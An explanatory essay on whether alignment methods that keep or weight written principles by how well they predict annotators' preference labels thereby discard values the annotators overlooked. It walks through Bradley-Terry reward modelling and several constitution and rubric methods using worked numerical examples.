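# Does calibrating alignment principles to annotator labels erase the values annotators overlooked?

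## Principles, preference labels and what a label does not record

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in large amounts of text. It will then continue a false or abusive passage as fluently as a good one, so developers train it further to make its answers helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers call this further training alignment. Developers guide this training with human annotators' choices between pairs of answers and with written principles such as "choose the response that respects privacy". Some recent methods check each principle against the annotators' choices and keep those that predict the choices well. The dispute is over what happens to a principle about something the annotators overlooked.

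### How a label comes about

A preference label records that an annotator, usually a paid contractor, chose one of two model responses to the same prompt. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One response might recommend more sleep, and the other a visit to the doctor.

Projects collect preference labels in different ways. To train InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine responses at a time (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs, and two contractors comparing the same pair agreed about 73% of the time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers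 showed crowdworkers two responses and largely let them "use their own intuitions" about what counts as helpful or harmful.

Later projects ask annotators for more care. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had three to five people judge each of some 40,000 pairs on a six-step scale and justify their judgment in a sentence or two. The guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prescribe a fixed reading order, because annotators tend to settle on a report after skimming its first paragraphs. They advise 10 to 15 minutes per pair, and the project flags and resamples any pair that took under three minutes. Annotators also note their main reason for each choice, but the project uses those notes only for auditing and trains on the choices alone. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems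 in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that a label records a choice, "not the rationale behind it".

### From labels to a reward model

Nobody can label every answer a model might give. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a score. The fitting rests on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches:

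P(A over B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and r(x, A) is the score of response A to that prompt. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers A to B. The logistic function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1 (e is the constant 2.718…). If A and B have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher, 88% if A scores two points higher, and 95% if A scores three points higher.

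Training runs this in reverse, from the annotators' choices to the scores. For each labelled pair, the computer calculates how probable the current scores make the annotator's choice, then adjusts the reward model to raise that probability. It does this by minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), averaged over the pairs. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences count, adding ten points to every response to a given prompt leaves the result unchanged. The finished reward model then scores new answers from the language model, and reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, shifts the language model towards answers that score well.

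The formula holds only under certain assumptions about annotators, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator perceives that value with a personal bias added, and the difference between the biases on two responses varies randomly around zero. Under these assumptions, mistakes average out as the number of labels grows. But an oversight that nearly all annotators share skews the labels in the same direction every time, so more labels only embed it more firmly in the scores.

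### What a constitution adds

A constitution is a list of principles used to judge or train a model. It makes explicit, in a page of plain language, what tens of thousands of labels leave implicit. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote 16 principles about harmlessness. In the first phase, a language model criticised and rewrote its own answers using principles drawn at random from the list. In the second, a model received a prompt, two responses and one random principle, and picked a response. Under one principle, it had to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The 182,831 comparisons made this way replaced human labels for harmlessness, while 135,296 human comparisons still supplied the labels for helpfulness. The comparisons were then used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, as before.

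The researchers chose the 16 principles themselves, "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", and thought a larger group should redo the work. They tried rewording principles to steer the model away from overreacting and accusing, and they had crowdworkers compare the finished models, but they did not test whether each principle predicted human choices. Later methods added that test. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), for instance, has a language model propose principles from labelled pairs and keeps those that help to reproduce the labels. The same test works for a rubric, which is a list of principles or checks written for one prompt or one kind of task. Calibration to labels means choosing which principles to keep, or how much each counts, by how well they predict preference labels.

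Clifford and colleagues describe a way to score a principle. A language model receives the principle and a pair of responses, then picks the response that the principle favours, or neither if the principle does not apply. Coverage is the share of pairs on which the principle favours one response. Agreement, which they call accuracy, is the share of those pairs on which the principle favours the response that the annotator chose.

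Suppose annotators have judged five pairs of responses to the tired user, and the constitution has two principles: "choose the response that explains possible causes" and "choose the response that tells the user to see a doctor".

| Pair | Annotator chose | "Explains causes" favours | "See a doctor" favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | B | B | silent |
| 3 | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | A | silent |
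| 5 | A | silent | B |

The principle about causes favours a response in pairs 1 to 4, so its coverage is 4/5, or 80%. It matches the annotator in pairs 1, 2 and 3, so its agreement is 3/4, or 75%. The principle about doctors favours a response in pairs 1, 3 and 5, so its coverage is 3/5, or 60%. It matches the annotator only in pair 3, so its agreement is 1/3, or 33%, which is below the 50% expected by chance. A method that selects principles by agreement will keep the first and drop or discount the second. Agreement this low could be bad luck over three covered pairs, but not over three thousand, and one would then want to know the cause.

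### Four reasons why a value leaves no trace

A principle may have zero coverage because no pair of responses differed on it. If both responses always advise a visit to the doctor, or neither ever does, annotators cannot show that they care about the advice. Real datasets have gaps of this sort. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the prompt "I'm struggling with a loss", to which some users would like a religious answer and others a secular one. If the model that supplies the candidates writes only secular answers, collecting more labels will not reveal this difference between users. On average across the models they tested, only 15% of sets of four sampled responses to everyday prompts included one with traditional values. Some gaps are deliberate. Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so a principle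 about refusing dangerous requests would apply to little of their data.

The annotator may also have missed something in the response. Response B is long, and its advice to see a doctor if the tiredness lasts more than two weeks comes in the last line. The annotator stops reading after the second paragraph and picks A for its crisp opening, but would have picked B after reading the last line. An overlooked value is one that annotators would have acted on had they noticed it was at stake. The notice rate is the share of relevant pairs on which they do notice the feature in question. The language model that applies the principle reads to the end, so the principle favours B and the table shows a disagreement. Extra annotators help only if they miss different things. Wang and colleagues discard pairs with large disagreements, partly because these suggest that annotators "missed important aspects"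 of the comparison. However, a pair on which everyone missed the same line produces no disagreement, so it stays in the dataset.

A third possibility is that the annotators noticed the advice but ranked something else higher. An annotator might read the last line, agree with it, and still pick A because A explains how poor sleep, anaemia or stress could cause the symptoms, while B explains nothing. The advice is then an outweighed value. Buyl and colleagues built their medical example to show such trade-offs. Accuracy, referral to experts and a calmer patient are all worth having, and annotators who rank them differently will prefer different responses.

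The annotators may also have rejected the value outright. An annotator who thinks "see your doctor" is a brush-off that frightens people and wastes appointments would count the last line against B.

Any of the last three stories could explain pairs 1 and 5 in the table. The votes and labels cannot distinguish between them, because in each story the annotator chose A and the doctor principle has the same coverage and agreement. If the pairs had never raised the matter, the responses would be different, but the choices could still be A, B, A, B, A. Anyone who has kept the responses can recognise that case because the principle's coverage would be zero.

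Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, gives this ambiguity a mathematical form. The Bradley-Terry formula makes the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the chance of choosing a response divided by the chance of not choosing it) equal to the difference in scores. Xing replaces that difference with

log-odds = η + β · Δ

where Δ is the difference in value that the annotator would find after weighing everything relevant, and β, which is never negative, measures how much attention the comparison gets. The term η stands for default habits, such as a liking for a familiar format. With η at 0 and β at 1 this is the old formula. Invented numbers show how the four cases can coincide. Xing does not divide Δ into parts, but dividing it into what the doctor's referral contributes and what everything else contributes makes the cases easy to compare:

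| What happened | η | β | Referral's part of Δ | Rest of Δ | Log-odds for B | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pair raised it | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1 in 3 |
| Not noticed | −0.69 | 0 | +2 | 0 | −0.69 | 1 in 3 |
| Outweighed | 0 | 1 | +1 | −1.69 | −0.69 | 1 in 3 |
| Rejected | 0 | 1 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 1 in 3 |

The referral is worth most to the annotators in the row where they did not see it, yet their labels there are the same as where they dislike it. Xing proves more generally that for any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of default habits will reproduce the observed choices exactly, so collecting more labels of the same kind does not help. Even a 50–50 split has two possible explanations. The responses may be about equally good, which Xing calls "hard because close", or one may be much better in a way that few annotators spot, which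 Xing calls "hard because hidden".

This difficulty predates language models. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that any behaviour is consistent with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. They argued that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because an explanation with the preferences reversed is about as simple as the sensible one. They concluded that inferring preferences requires assumptions from outside the behaviour. Even a weak assumption can help considerably. Freer and Nosratabadi (2022), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, reanalysed data from choice experiments while allowing that people may not have looked at every option. Under the standard model of limited attention, they could recover no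 preferences for 63% of the subjects. Once they assumed that everybody makes at least one comparison before deciding, they recovered some preferences for every subject, and about a third of what full attention would have revealed.

A fair number of real labels are open to the same doubt. Buyl and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of responses from two public datasets. Where every applicable principle favoured the same response, human annotators had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues class these choices as arbitrary, which seems premature. An annotator may have missed something GPT-4o picked up, cared about something outside the 21 principles, or thought the principles wrong. GPT-4o may also have misjudged the pair.

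When a method drops the doctor principle because it predicts choices badly, it may be removing a rule people do not want, or a value they would have supported if they had read to the last line. There are three possible answers to whether calibrating principles to labels erases the values annotators overlooked. One is that it does, because the method counts failing to notice a value as voting against it. Another is that calibration rightly corrects principles, since whoever writes a constitution can be wrong about what people want, and people's choices are the best available check. A third is that the loss happens before calibration, when developers select the prompts, generate the responses and decide how long annotators get to read them.

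## How the methods keep, weight or discard a principle

In the example above, the principle about seeing a doctor matched the annotators on one in three of the pairs it covered. Some methods would delete it for matching so rarely, while others would reword it, discard the whole rubric that contains it, or change its weight. Whether an overlooked value survives can therefore depend on the method. A principle that rarely applies also faces different risks from one that the labels often contradict.

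### Pruning single principles

Inverse Constitutional AI, the method of Findeis and colleagues, builds a constitution from labelled pairs in five steps:

1. A language model reads a pair of responses, sees which one the annotator chose, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. An embedding model converts each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups proposals with similar meanings.
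3. The method picks one proposal at random from each group and drops the others as duplicates.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and the method counts how often the principle's vote matches the label.
5. The method drops principles that do not help to reproduce the labels and, by default, any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and keeps the top few, usually five.

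With N labelled pairs, the ranking score in the last step works out as

correct − incorrect = N × coverage × (2 × agreement − 1)

For the five pairs about the tired user, the principle about causes scores 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2. The principle about doctors scores 5 × 0.6 × (−0.33) ≈ −1, so the method deletes it.

Because the score multiplies coverage by a measure of agreement, a principle that applies to most pairs can outrank one that matches the labels more often but applies to few. Findeis and colleagues tested some suspicious principles on 7,490 labels from PRISM, a dataset in which a diverse group of people compared responses on value-laden and controversial topics. A principle favouring the quality "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to 96.9% of the pairs and matched 57.7% of the labels on them, which gives a score of about 1,120. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 71.6%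 of the labels on the pairs it applied to, but those were only 17.7% of the total, so it would rank lower, with a score of about 570. The test was meant to expose biases, and nobody recommended either principle.

The 10% floor disadvantages rare values more than the ranking does. In the same data, a principle favouring divisive political statements applied to 6.6% of the pairs, and the labels went against it on 61% of those. The opposite principle, against divisive statements, would fit the annotators' labels fairly well and score about 107. The default floor would still remove it, even though the dataset was built around controversial topics. Findeis and colleagues found no direct evidence of social or cultural biases in their constitutions, and they suspect this is partly because constitutions favour broadly applicable principles, while such biases often affect small subsets of the data.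 The same reasoning would apply to a value that matters in few conversations.

The floor has a sound statistical justification. Clifford and colleagues ran the original method of generating principles on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 labelled pairs, and allowed principles with very low coverage. With the model DeepSeek v3.1, half of the 30 principles they selected each covered at most 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs. Agreement averaged 88% on the training pairs and 59% on the held-out ones. A principle that matches the labels on both of the pairs it covers has perfect agreement, but two matches are very weak evidence for it. A method that uses only labels cannot distinguish a rare value from a coincidence, so the floor discards both.

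A value can also drop out in the first step, before any test, because the model that proposes principles has to explain the annotator's choice. If the annotator preferred response A to response B, which ends with the referral, the model will cite merits of A and faults of B. It will therefore propose a principle favoring referrals mainly from pairs in which the annotator chose the response that contained one. From the other pairs, it might even propose a principle against sending people to the doctor.

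This need not matter when the method is used to explain a dataset, which Findeis and colleagues present as its main purpose. They describe the constitution as a "lossy" compression, and a summary may leave out rare things. But they also suggest using constitutions to label new data, and in one experiment they built constitutions from 100 labels and applied them to 1,000 further pairs. If a constitution omits a value, the new labels won't reflect it unless the judging model applies it without being instructed to.

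The test and the filter account for much of a constitution's fit to the labels. In one experiment, Findeis and colleagues reversed the AlpacaEval labels so that a judging model could not match them by relying on its built-in preferences. Constitutions from the full method reproduced 66% of the reversed labels. When the researchers replaced the test and the filter with a random draw, the figure fell to 41%.

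ICAI+, the 2026 refinement by Clifford and colleagues, tests candidates earlier and on fewer pairs. It draws up to 100 labelled pairs and applies each candidate to them one at a time. Depending on the setting, it starts to discard candidates with coverage below 4% after 20 pairs, or below 2% after 50. Once a candidate has cast more than four votes, ICAI+ discards it if its agreement is below 55%, or 60% in one configuration. If the candidate passes by less than ten percentage points, ICAI+ gives a language model a few pairs on which the candidate matched the label and a few on which it did not, and the model writes a new version. The new version goes through the same tests. ICAI+ continues until 50 principles have passed.

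A second procedure picks 30 of the 50 principles. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds the principle that most improves how well the list's majority vote matches the training labels. This favours principles that correct the mistakes of those already on the list. A principle with low coverage can be added only by changing the verdict on the few pairs where it applies.

The 2% floor gives rare principles a better chance than the original 10% does, but with small samples, chance can easily lead ICAI+ to discard a principle that meets its own standard. The floor takes effect at the 51st pair, when a principle needs at least two relevant pairs to pass. If the pairs come in random order, a principle that applies to 3% of pairs overall will fall short 55% of the time. Similarly, a principle needs three matches with annotators by its fifth vote, and one that agrees with them 70% of the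 time overall will have fewer than three 16% of the time.

Rewriting can rescue a badly worded value. Many of the rewritten principles have gained an exception, such as preferring concrete details unless the prompt asks for brevity. But rewriting could also turn the annotators' blind spots into part of the principle. Suppose annotators notice the advice to see a doctor when it opens a response but miss it when it comes last, and the principle's agreement is 60%. The rewriting model will receive successes with the advice at the top and failures with it at the bottom. "Choose the response that opens by telling the user to see a doctor" fits both, so it would probably pass. The principle would then treat the position of the advice as part of what people value. At 33% agreement, as in the earlier example, ICAI+ discards the principle without trying to rewrite it.

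### Rejecting whole rubrics

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric for each prompt after showing it the responses and their ranking. Each rubric contains hard rules, which come from explicit demands in the prompt, and more general principles. The rubric for one prompt, which asked for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, had three hard rules, including the length limit, and five principles, such as keeping a consistent tone.

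The same language model then judges the responses again, this time using the rubric. If there are two responses, the rubric stays in the dataset only if the verdict matches the label. If there are more, the model judges every pair. The rubric then stays only if the verdicts match at least half of the labels, and only with the pairs where they match. For example, if there are four responses, and so six pairs, a rubric whose verdicts match four of the labels enters the training data with those four pairs, and the other two are dropped. The reward model is therefore never trained on a pair whose label conflicts with the rubric.

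A single criterion does not have to match the label to pass this filter. Suppose the rubric for the tired user mentions referral to a doctor along with four criteria that favour response A. If the judge considers all five and picks A, as the annotator did, the filter keeps the whole rubric, including the referral. If the rubric instead makes the referral a hard rule and the judge picks B, the filter discards the whole rubric, including criteria nobody would object to. So an overlooked value survives this filter only if it doesn't change the verdict.

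A criterion is not dropped just for being rare, because there is no minimum coverage requirement. A criterion about privacy can appear in the rubric of the one prompt that needs it. Losses can still spread to other prompts, because Liu and colleagues train a smaller model on the surviving rubrics and use it to write rubrics for new prompts. If hard rules about referral rarely survived, the smaller model will rarely write them.

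Reward models and programs, not people, produced many of the labels in this dataset. Liu and colleagues had two reward models rank the responses to the science and medicine prompts. For another part of the data, programs checked whether a response followed verifiable instructions. These programs don't skip parts of a response as a human annotator might, but a reward model can pass on whatever its own annotators missed. The filter then uses the reward model's ranking as the standard that a medical rubric has to meet. Liu and colleagues concede that their rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets, particularly for "subjective or culturally nuanced criteria".

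When Qwen-3-8B was only prompted to write rubrics and judge by them, it predicted preferences with an average accuracy of 57.7% across the benchmarks. Training it on the filtered data raised this to 70.1%, but that gain combines the effect of the filter with the effect of training on rubrics, so it does not show how much each contributes.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar check to much shorter rubrics. A large language model first describes each response on whichever dimensions seem relevant, such as logic or safety, and backs each remark with a passage from the text. It then writes a few criteria that best explain why one response won. If a judge using those criteria picks the other response, the method discards the whole set. A criterion that both responses meet equally well is unlikely to enter the rubric, because the criteria have to explain a difference.

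They chose short rubrics partly because of a deletion experiment on existing rubric data. They removed criteria at random, retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy again. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 95.65% to 95.23%, and they concluded that many criteria are redundant. That may well be right, but the experiment also shows that accuracy is a poor guide to what a rubric contains. A developer who deletes the only criterion protecting an overlooked value might see no larger drop.

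Whole constitutions can also differ while fitting the labels about equally well. Clifford and colleagues built one on PRISM with DeepSeek v3.1 and another with GPT-4o-mini. They reproduced 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out labels, respectively, but their principles had little in common. The DeepSeek list included expressing understanding of the user's concern, while the GPT-4o-mini list included giving practical advice on cash flow. Labels may rule out a principle that fits badly, but they leave a wide choice among those that fit about equally well.

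### Selecting or weighting to fit

In Auto-Rubric, the labels determine how each criterion is worded but play no direct part in which criteria make the final list. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, have a language model write criteria that explain the choice in one labelled pair. A judge then applies the criteria. If it picks the wrong response, the model revises them and the judge tries again, up to ten times. More than 90% of the rubrics reproduce their label within three to five rounds. As in ICAI+, a criterion that points away from the label is therefore rewritten, but here the revision has to fit only one pair, and even a criterion that doesn't fit at all is revised.

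The criteria from many pairs then go into a common pool, and Auto-Rubric selects a varied set from it. It turns each criterion into an embedding and measures the variety of a set of n criteria by its coding rate:

C = ½ · ln det( I + EᵀE / (ε² · n) )

The columns of E are the embeddings, I is the identity matrix, det is the determinant, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. A single criterion with an embedding of length 1 has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate unchanged. Adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning instead, whose embedding is at a right angle to the first, raises the rate to 1.10. At each step the method adds the criterion that raises the rate most, without using coverage or agreement.

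This works well for a rare value if it gets into the pool. A privacy criterion from a single pair may be unlike everything else there and so be among the first selected. But the procedure stopped after 70 pairs because new criteria no longer added enough variety. A random sample of 70 has about a 50% chance of including a value that is at stake in one pair in a hundred, and a 7% chance if the value is at stake in one in a thousand. Xie and colleagues read the early stop as a sign that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, but a sample of 70 pairs provides little information about values this rare.

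The source of the pairs also matters. One version of the rubrics came from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which was filtered to exclude unsafe content. Xie and colleagues warn that criteria from general conversations may miss the nuances of specialised areas such as adversarial safety, where users deliberately try to get harmful answers.

They also measured what the check against labels adds. When the model revised its criteria without learning whether they had reproduced the label, a Qwen3-32B judge using them scored 81.98% on RewardBench2 and 85.79% on RM-Bench, two tests of whether a judge picks the better response. With the check, it scored 82.27% and 88.11%, gains of about 0.3 and 2.3 percentage points. Xie and colleagues group the final list of about 60 criteria under five headings without numerical weights, and the judging model decides how to balance them.

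Other methods do learn numbers from the labels. Findeis and colleagues name regression, which would give each principle a weight, as a promising extension of their own method. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how such weights behave. Take a single principle, and let v be +1 if it favours response A, −1 if it favours B and 0 if it is silent. Set the log-odds that an annotator chooses A to w · v. The weight that makes the observed labels most probable is then

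w = ln( agreement / (1 − agreement) )

At 75% agreement the weight is 1.10, at 50% it is 0, and at 33%, the figure for the doctor principle, it is −0.69. The formula does not include coverage, so a rare principle can receive a large weight. However, the estimate will be uncertain, and regressions that penalise large weights will pull it towards zero.

Suppose annotators never notice a referral, and nothing else about the responses that contain one sways them. Agreement then settles near 50% and the weight near 0, which has the same effect as pruning by agreement. But if referrals tend to come in long responses and annotators dislike length, agreement falls below 50% and the weight turns negative. A reward built on that weight is higher when a response omits the referral, which is worse than having no principle about referrals at all. The developer can guard against this by forbidding negative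 weights, or by adding a principle about length and fitting both weights together, so that the regression can attribute the annotators' dislike to length. Tests of one principle at a time, like those in Inverse Constitutional AI and ICAI+, cannot make that correction.

Clifford and colleagues compare several other ways of combining principles. In a priority vote, the applicable principle that agrees most with the labels decides alone. A rare principle that fits the labels well therefore overrides all the others wherever it applies, whereas in a majority vote it casts one of up to 30 votes. A principle that fits badly decides only when no better one applies. The team also trained decision trees, which learn from the labels what to conclude from each combination of votes. A small tree uses only a few principles to reach a verdict, so most of the constitution may have no influence on it. Although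 the three methods treat a rare principle differently, the ICAI+ principles had similar results on held-out labels, reaching 64.6% with a majority vote, 62.5% with a priority vote and 62.3% with a single tree.

A developer can also let the weights vary with the prompt. *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two such systems. One, from *Data-Adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers, uses a separate network to select the relevant rules for each input. The other trains a three-layer network to set the weights. A rule about privacy could then count heavily when a user asks for somebody's address and not at all when a user asks for a recipe. This removes the penalty on values that are rarely relevant, but each value then depends on a network detecting when it applies.

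### Weighting by the spread of the ratings

Li and colleagues' own method, ENCORE, sets the weights without comparing any rule with the labels. A language model scores responses by each rule, and ENCORE gives less weight to rules whose scores are widely spread. Li and colleagues justify this on the grounds that such rules tend to predict human choices badly, so the spread can be used in place of a direct measure of agreement with those choices.

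With help from GPT-4, they selected ten safety rules from a pool of 100, on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and cybercrime. The model Llama3-70B-Instruct then rated both responses in about 70,000 labelled pairs on every rule, from 0 to 1. For each rule k, they measured the spread by its entropy:

H_k = −Σ p(z) · ln p(z)

Here p(z) is the share of responses that received the rating z, and the sum runs over all the ratings that occur. If every response gets the same rating, the entropy is 0. If eleven different ratings are equally common, it is ln 11, or 2.4. The weight of rule k is

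w_k = e^(−H_k/τ) / Σ_j e^(−H_j/τ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the rules, so the weights add up to 1. The constant τ controls how severe the penalty is, and Li and colleagues set it to 2. On an eleven-step scale, a rule with zero entropy then gets at most 3.3 times the weight of the rule with the most even spread. ENCORE can therefore reduce a rule's weight but never to zero. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter version that keeps the five rules with the lowest entropy, weights them equally and drops the other five.

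Entropy and accuracy have a strong negative correlation. Across the ten rules it was −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.93 on the two combined. It was −0.94 when a smaller model did the rating, and −0.89 with twenty rules. But each figure comes from only ten or twenty points, and the rules overlap in subject, so the correlations are good evidence about these rules but weaker evidence about rules in general.

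A rule with high entropy does not necessarily resemble random guessing, though Li and colleagues explain the correlation that way. For example, across 50 pairs, a rule could rate the chosen response 0.4 and the rejected one 0.2 in half of them, and 0.8 and 0.6 in the other half. The four ratings would be equally common, so the entropy would be 1.39, the maximum for four ratings, yet the rule would order every pair correctly. Another rule might be one that almost no response breaks, so that 99 of the 100 responses get a rating of 1 and the other gets 0. Its entropy would be 0.06, but it would distinguish between the responses in only one pair. If these were the only two rules, ENCORE would give the first a weight of 0.34 and the second 0.66.

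Their supporting theorem contains the same mistake. According to the theorem, the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule stays near zero if it starts there and the weights are fitted to labels by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that reduces the error. The theorem defines a maximally entropic rule as one that does not rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. But that definition depends on which response gets the higher rating, whereas entropy depends on how common each rating is. In the example with four ratings, every pair contributes −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1 to the gradient when all the weights are zero, so the first step increases the weight of a rule with the highest possible entropy.

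The proof does establish that if a rule's ratings are unrelated to the labels, fitting does not move its weight away from zero. This applies to a value that annotators never notice, provided it is also unrelated to anything they do notice. The theorem therefore explains how fitting weights to labels can erase an overlooked value, but it gives no reason to penalise entropy.

ENCORE can favor such a value. If nearly every response complies with a rule against a rare but serious harm, the rule's ratings have low entropy and ENCORE gives it more weight, whereas Inverse Constitutional AI would delete it for low coverage. If all the ratings are identical, the high weight has no effect, because it adds the same amount to every response's score, but the rule is still in place if a later response breaks it. Li and colleagues similarly note that constant ratings may reflect a confident judgment that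 all the responses satisfy the rule.

ENCORE handles a rule less well when the rule is often irrelevant to the prompt. The rating model has no "not relevant" option and must return a number. Of the ten rules, the one on violence had notably high entropy. Under that rule, a response should "condemn violence", which few responses have reason to do, so a rating model could reasonably give an unrelated response a high, low or middling score. ENCORE would then discount the rule because of its wording, regardless of what the annotators thought about violence.

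On the safety part of RewardBench, the 2025 version of ENCORE scored 88.5%, against 85.5% for equal weights and 86.0% for the three-layer network. The stricter version with five rules scored 87.3%, and five rules picked at random scored 84.3%. Most of ENCORE's gain over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, DoNotAnswer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy hardly changed on three tasks and rose from 70.4% to 72.4% on the fifth, which checks that the reward model favours answering harmless questions. ENCORE also did better in a repeat with another base model, by 83.1% to 77.7%, but its scores on the individual tasks are identical to those of the five-rule version on the first model, which averaged 87.3%, so at least one of those two rows of results must contain an error.

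Labels also had some influence on these results through the base model, which came from Skywork, a reward model trained on preference pairs. Anything those pairs left out could already have shaped it. The five tasks test whether the model favours refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, not each of the ten rules individually, so a reward model could do well on them after losing most of its sensitivity to, say, intellectual property.

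The table compares how the methods treat a principle that applies to few pairs, one that the labels often contradict, and one that never favours either response.

| Method | Rare principle | Often contradicted principle | Silent principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Deletes it below 10% coverage | Deletes it | Deletes it |
| ICAI+ | Deletes it below 2% or 4% coverage | Deletes it below 55% or 60% agreement, rewrites it if slightly above | Deletes it |
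| OpenRubrics | Can keep it in the rubrics of the prompts that need it | Discards the whole rubric if the verdict contradicts the label | Can keep it, above all if the prompt demands it |
| CDRRM | Can keep it in the rubrics of the prompts that need it | Discards the whole rubric if the verdict contradicts the label | Seldom writes it, because it explains no difference |
| Auto-Rubric | Tends to select it if one of the sampled pairs raises it | Rewrites the criteria, up to ten times | Seldom writes it, because it explains no difference |
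| Regression on the labels | Gives it an uncertain weight, which may be large | Gives it a negative weight unless the developer forbids this | Learns nothing about its weight |
| ENCORE | Raises its weight if nearly all responses get the same rating | Takes no account of the contradiction | Gives it a high weight without effect if all ratings are equal |

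## The case that calibration erases overlooked values

Most of the methods above let the labels decide whether a principle keeps its place. The argument that this erases values the annotators overlooked has six steps:

1. Some pairs of responses differ on something that annotators would act on if they noticed it, and they often fail to notice it.
2. Annotators who miss it choose on other grounds, such as length or a confident tone. Those grounds either have nothing to do with the value or favour the response that violates it.
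3. The labels therefore support a principle about the value less strongly than the same annotators would after a closer look, and may even contradict it.
4. Calibration deletes or discounts a principle that the labels support weakly, whatever the reason for the weakness.
5. Nothing later in the process puts the value back.
6. So calibration erases some values that annotators hold.

What annotators notice, how they choose when they miss something, and whether anything restores the overlooked value are empirical questions. The claim about deleting and discounting applies to most of the methods in the previous section, but not to ENCORE, which sets its weights without using the labels. The third step follows from the first two, but how weak the support becomes, and whether it turns into opposition, depend on a few numbers.

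### From noticing to agreement

Take the principle "choose the response that respects privacy", and pairs in which one response reveals something private and the other does not. For example, an assistant drafts an email telling a client that a meeting has moved, and one of two drafts mentions the user's hospital appointment. Let q be the notice rate, here the probability that an annotator sees the leak. Annotators who see it choose the other draft. Annotators who miss it choose the leaking draft with probability b. The agreement between the principle and the labels is then

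a = q + (1 − q)(1 − b)

The first term is the share of annotators who see the leak, and the second is the share who miss it but choose the discreet draft anyway. Rearranging gives a = 1 − b(1 − q), so a label contradicts the principle only when an annotator misses the leak and picks the draft containing it.

Economists use a similar quantity. In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, Manzini and Mariotti (2014) modelled people who consider each available option with some unobservable probability and then choose the best of those they considered. They proved that choices reveal both the preferences and the probabilities in this model, but the proof uses choices from different menus of options. Attention in their model also applies to whole options, whereas an annotator who compares two drafts has looked at both and may still have missed one line. The labels give a single number, a, which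 is not enough to recover both q and b. Agreement of 65% could mean that annotators see 30% of the leaks and otherwise choose at random, or that they see none and mildly prefer the discreet draft's style.

Missed privacy leaks are a practical concern. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared messages written by AI agents and marked any that leaked sensitive information. The researchers expected them to miss some leaks even though the task told them to look. After committing to an answer, annotators saw a neutral list of what each message contained and could revise. Annotators told only to pick the better response have less reason to look for leaks. The 30% notice rate in the example below is invented.

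### How a rare principle loses its place

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 labelled pairs. The privacy principle covers 1% of them, annotators notice 30% of the leaks, and those who miss a leak choose at random, so b is 0.5. Agreement is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A second principle, "choose the response with clearer formatting", covers 60% of the pairs and has agreement of 0.55.

| | Privacy | Formatting |
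|---|---|---|
| Covered pairs | 100 | 6,000 |
| Agreement | 65% | 55% |
| Correct minus incorrect votes | +30 | +600 |
| Fitted weight without a penalty | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| Lasso penalty at which the weight reaches zero | 0.0015 | 0.03 |

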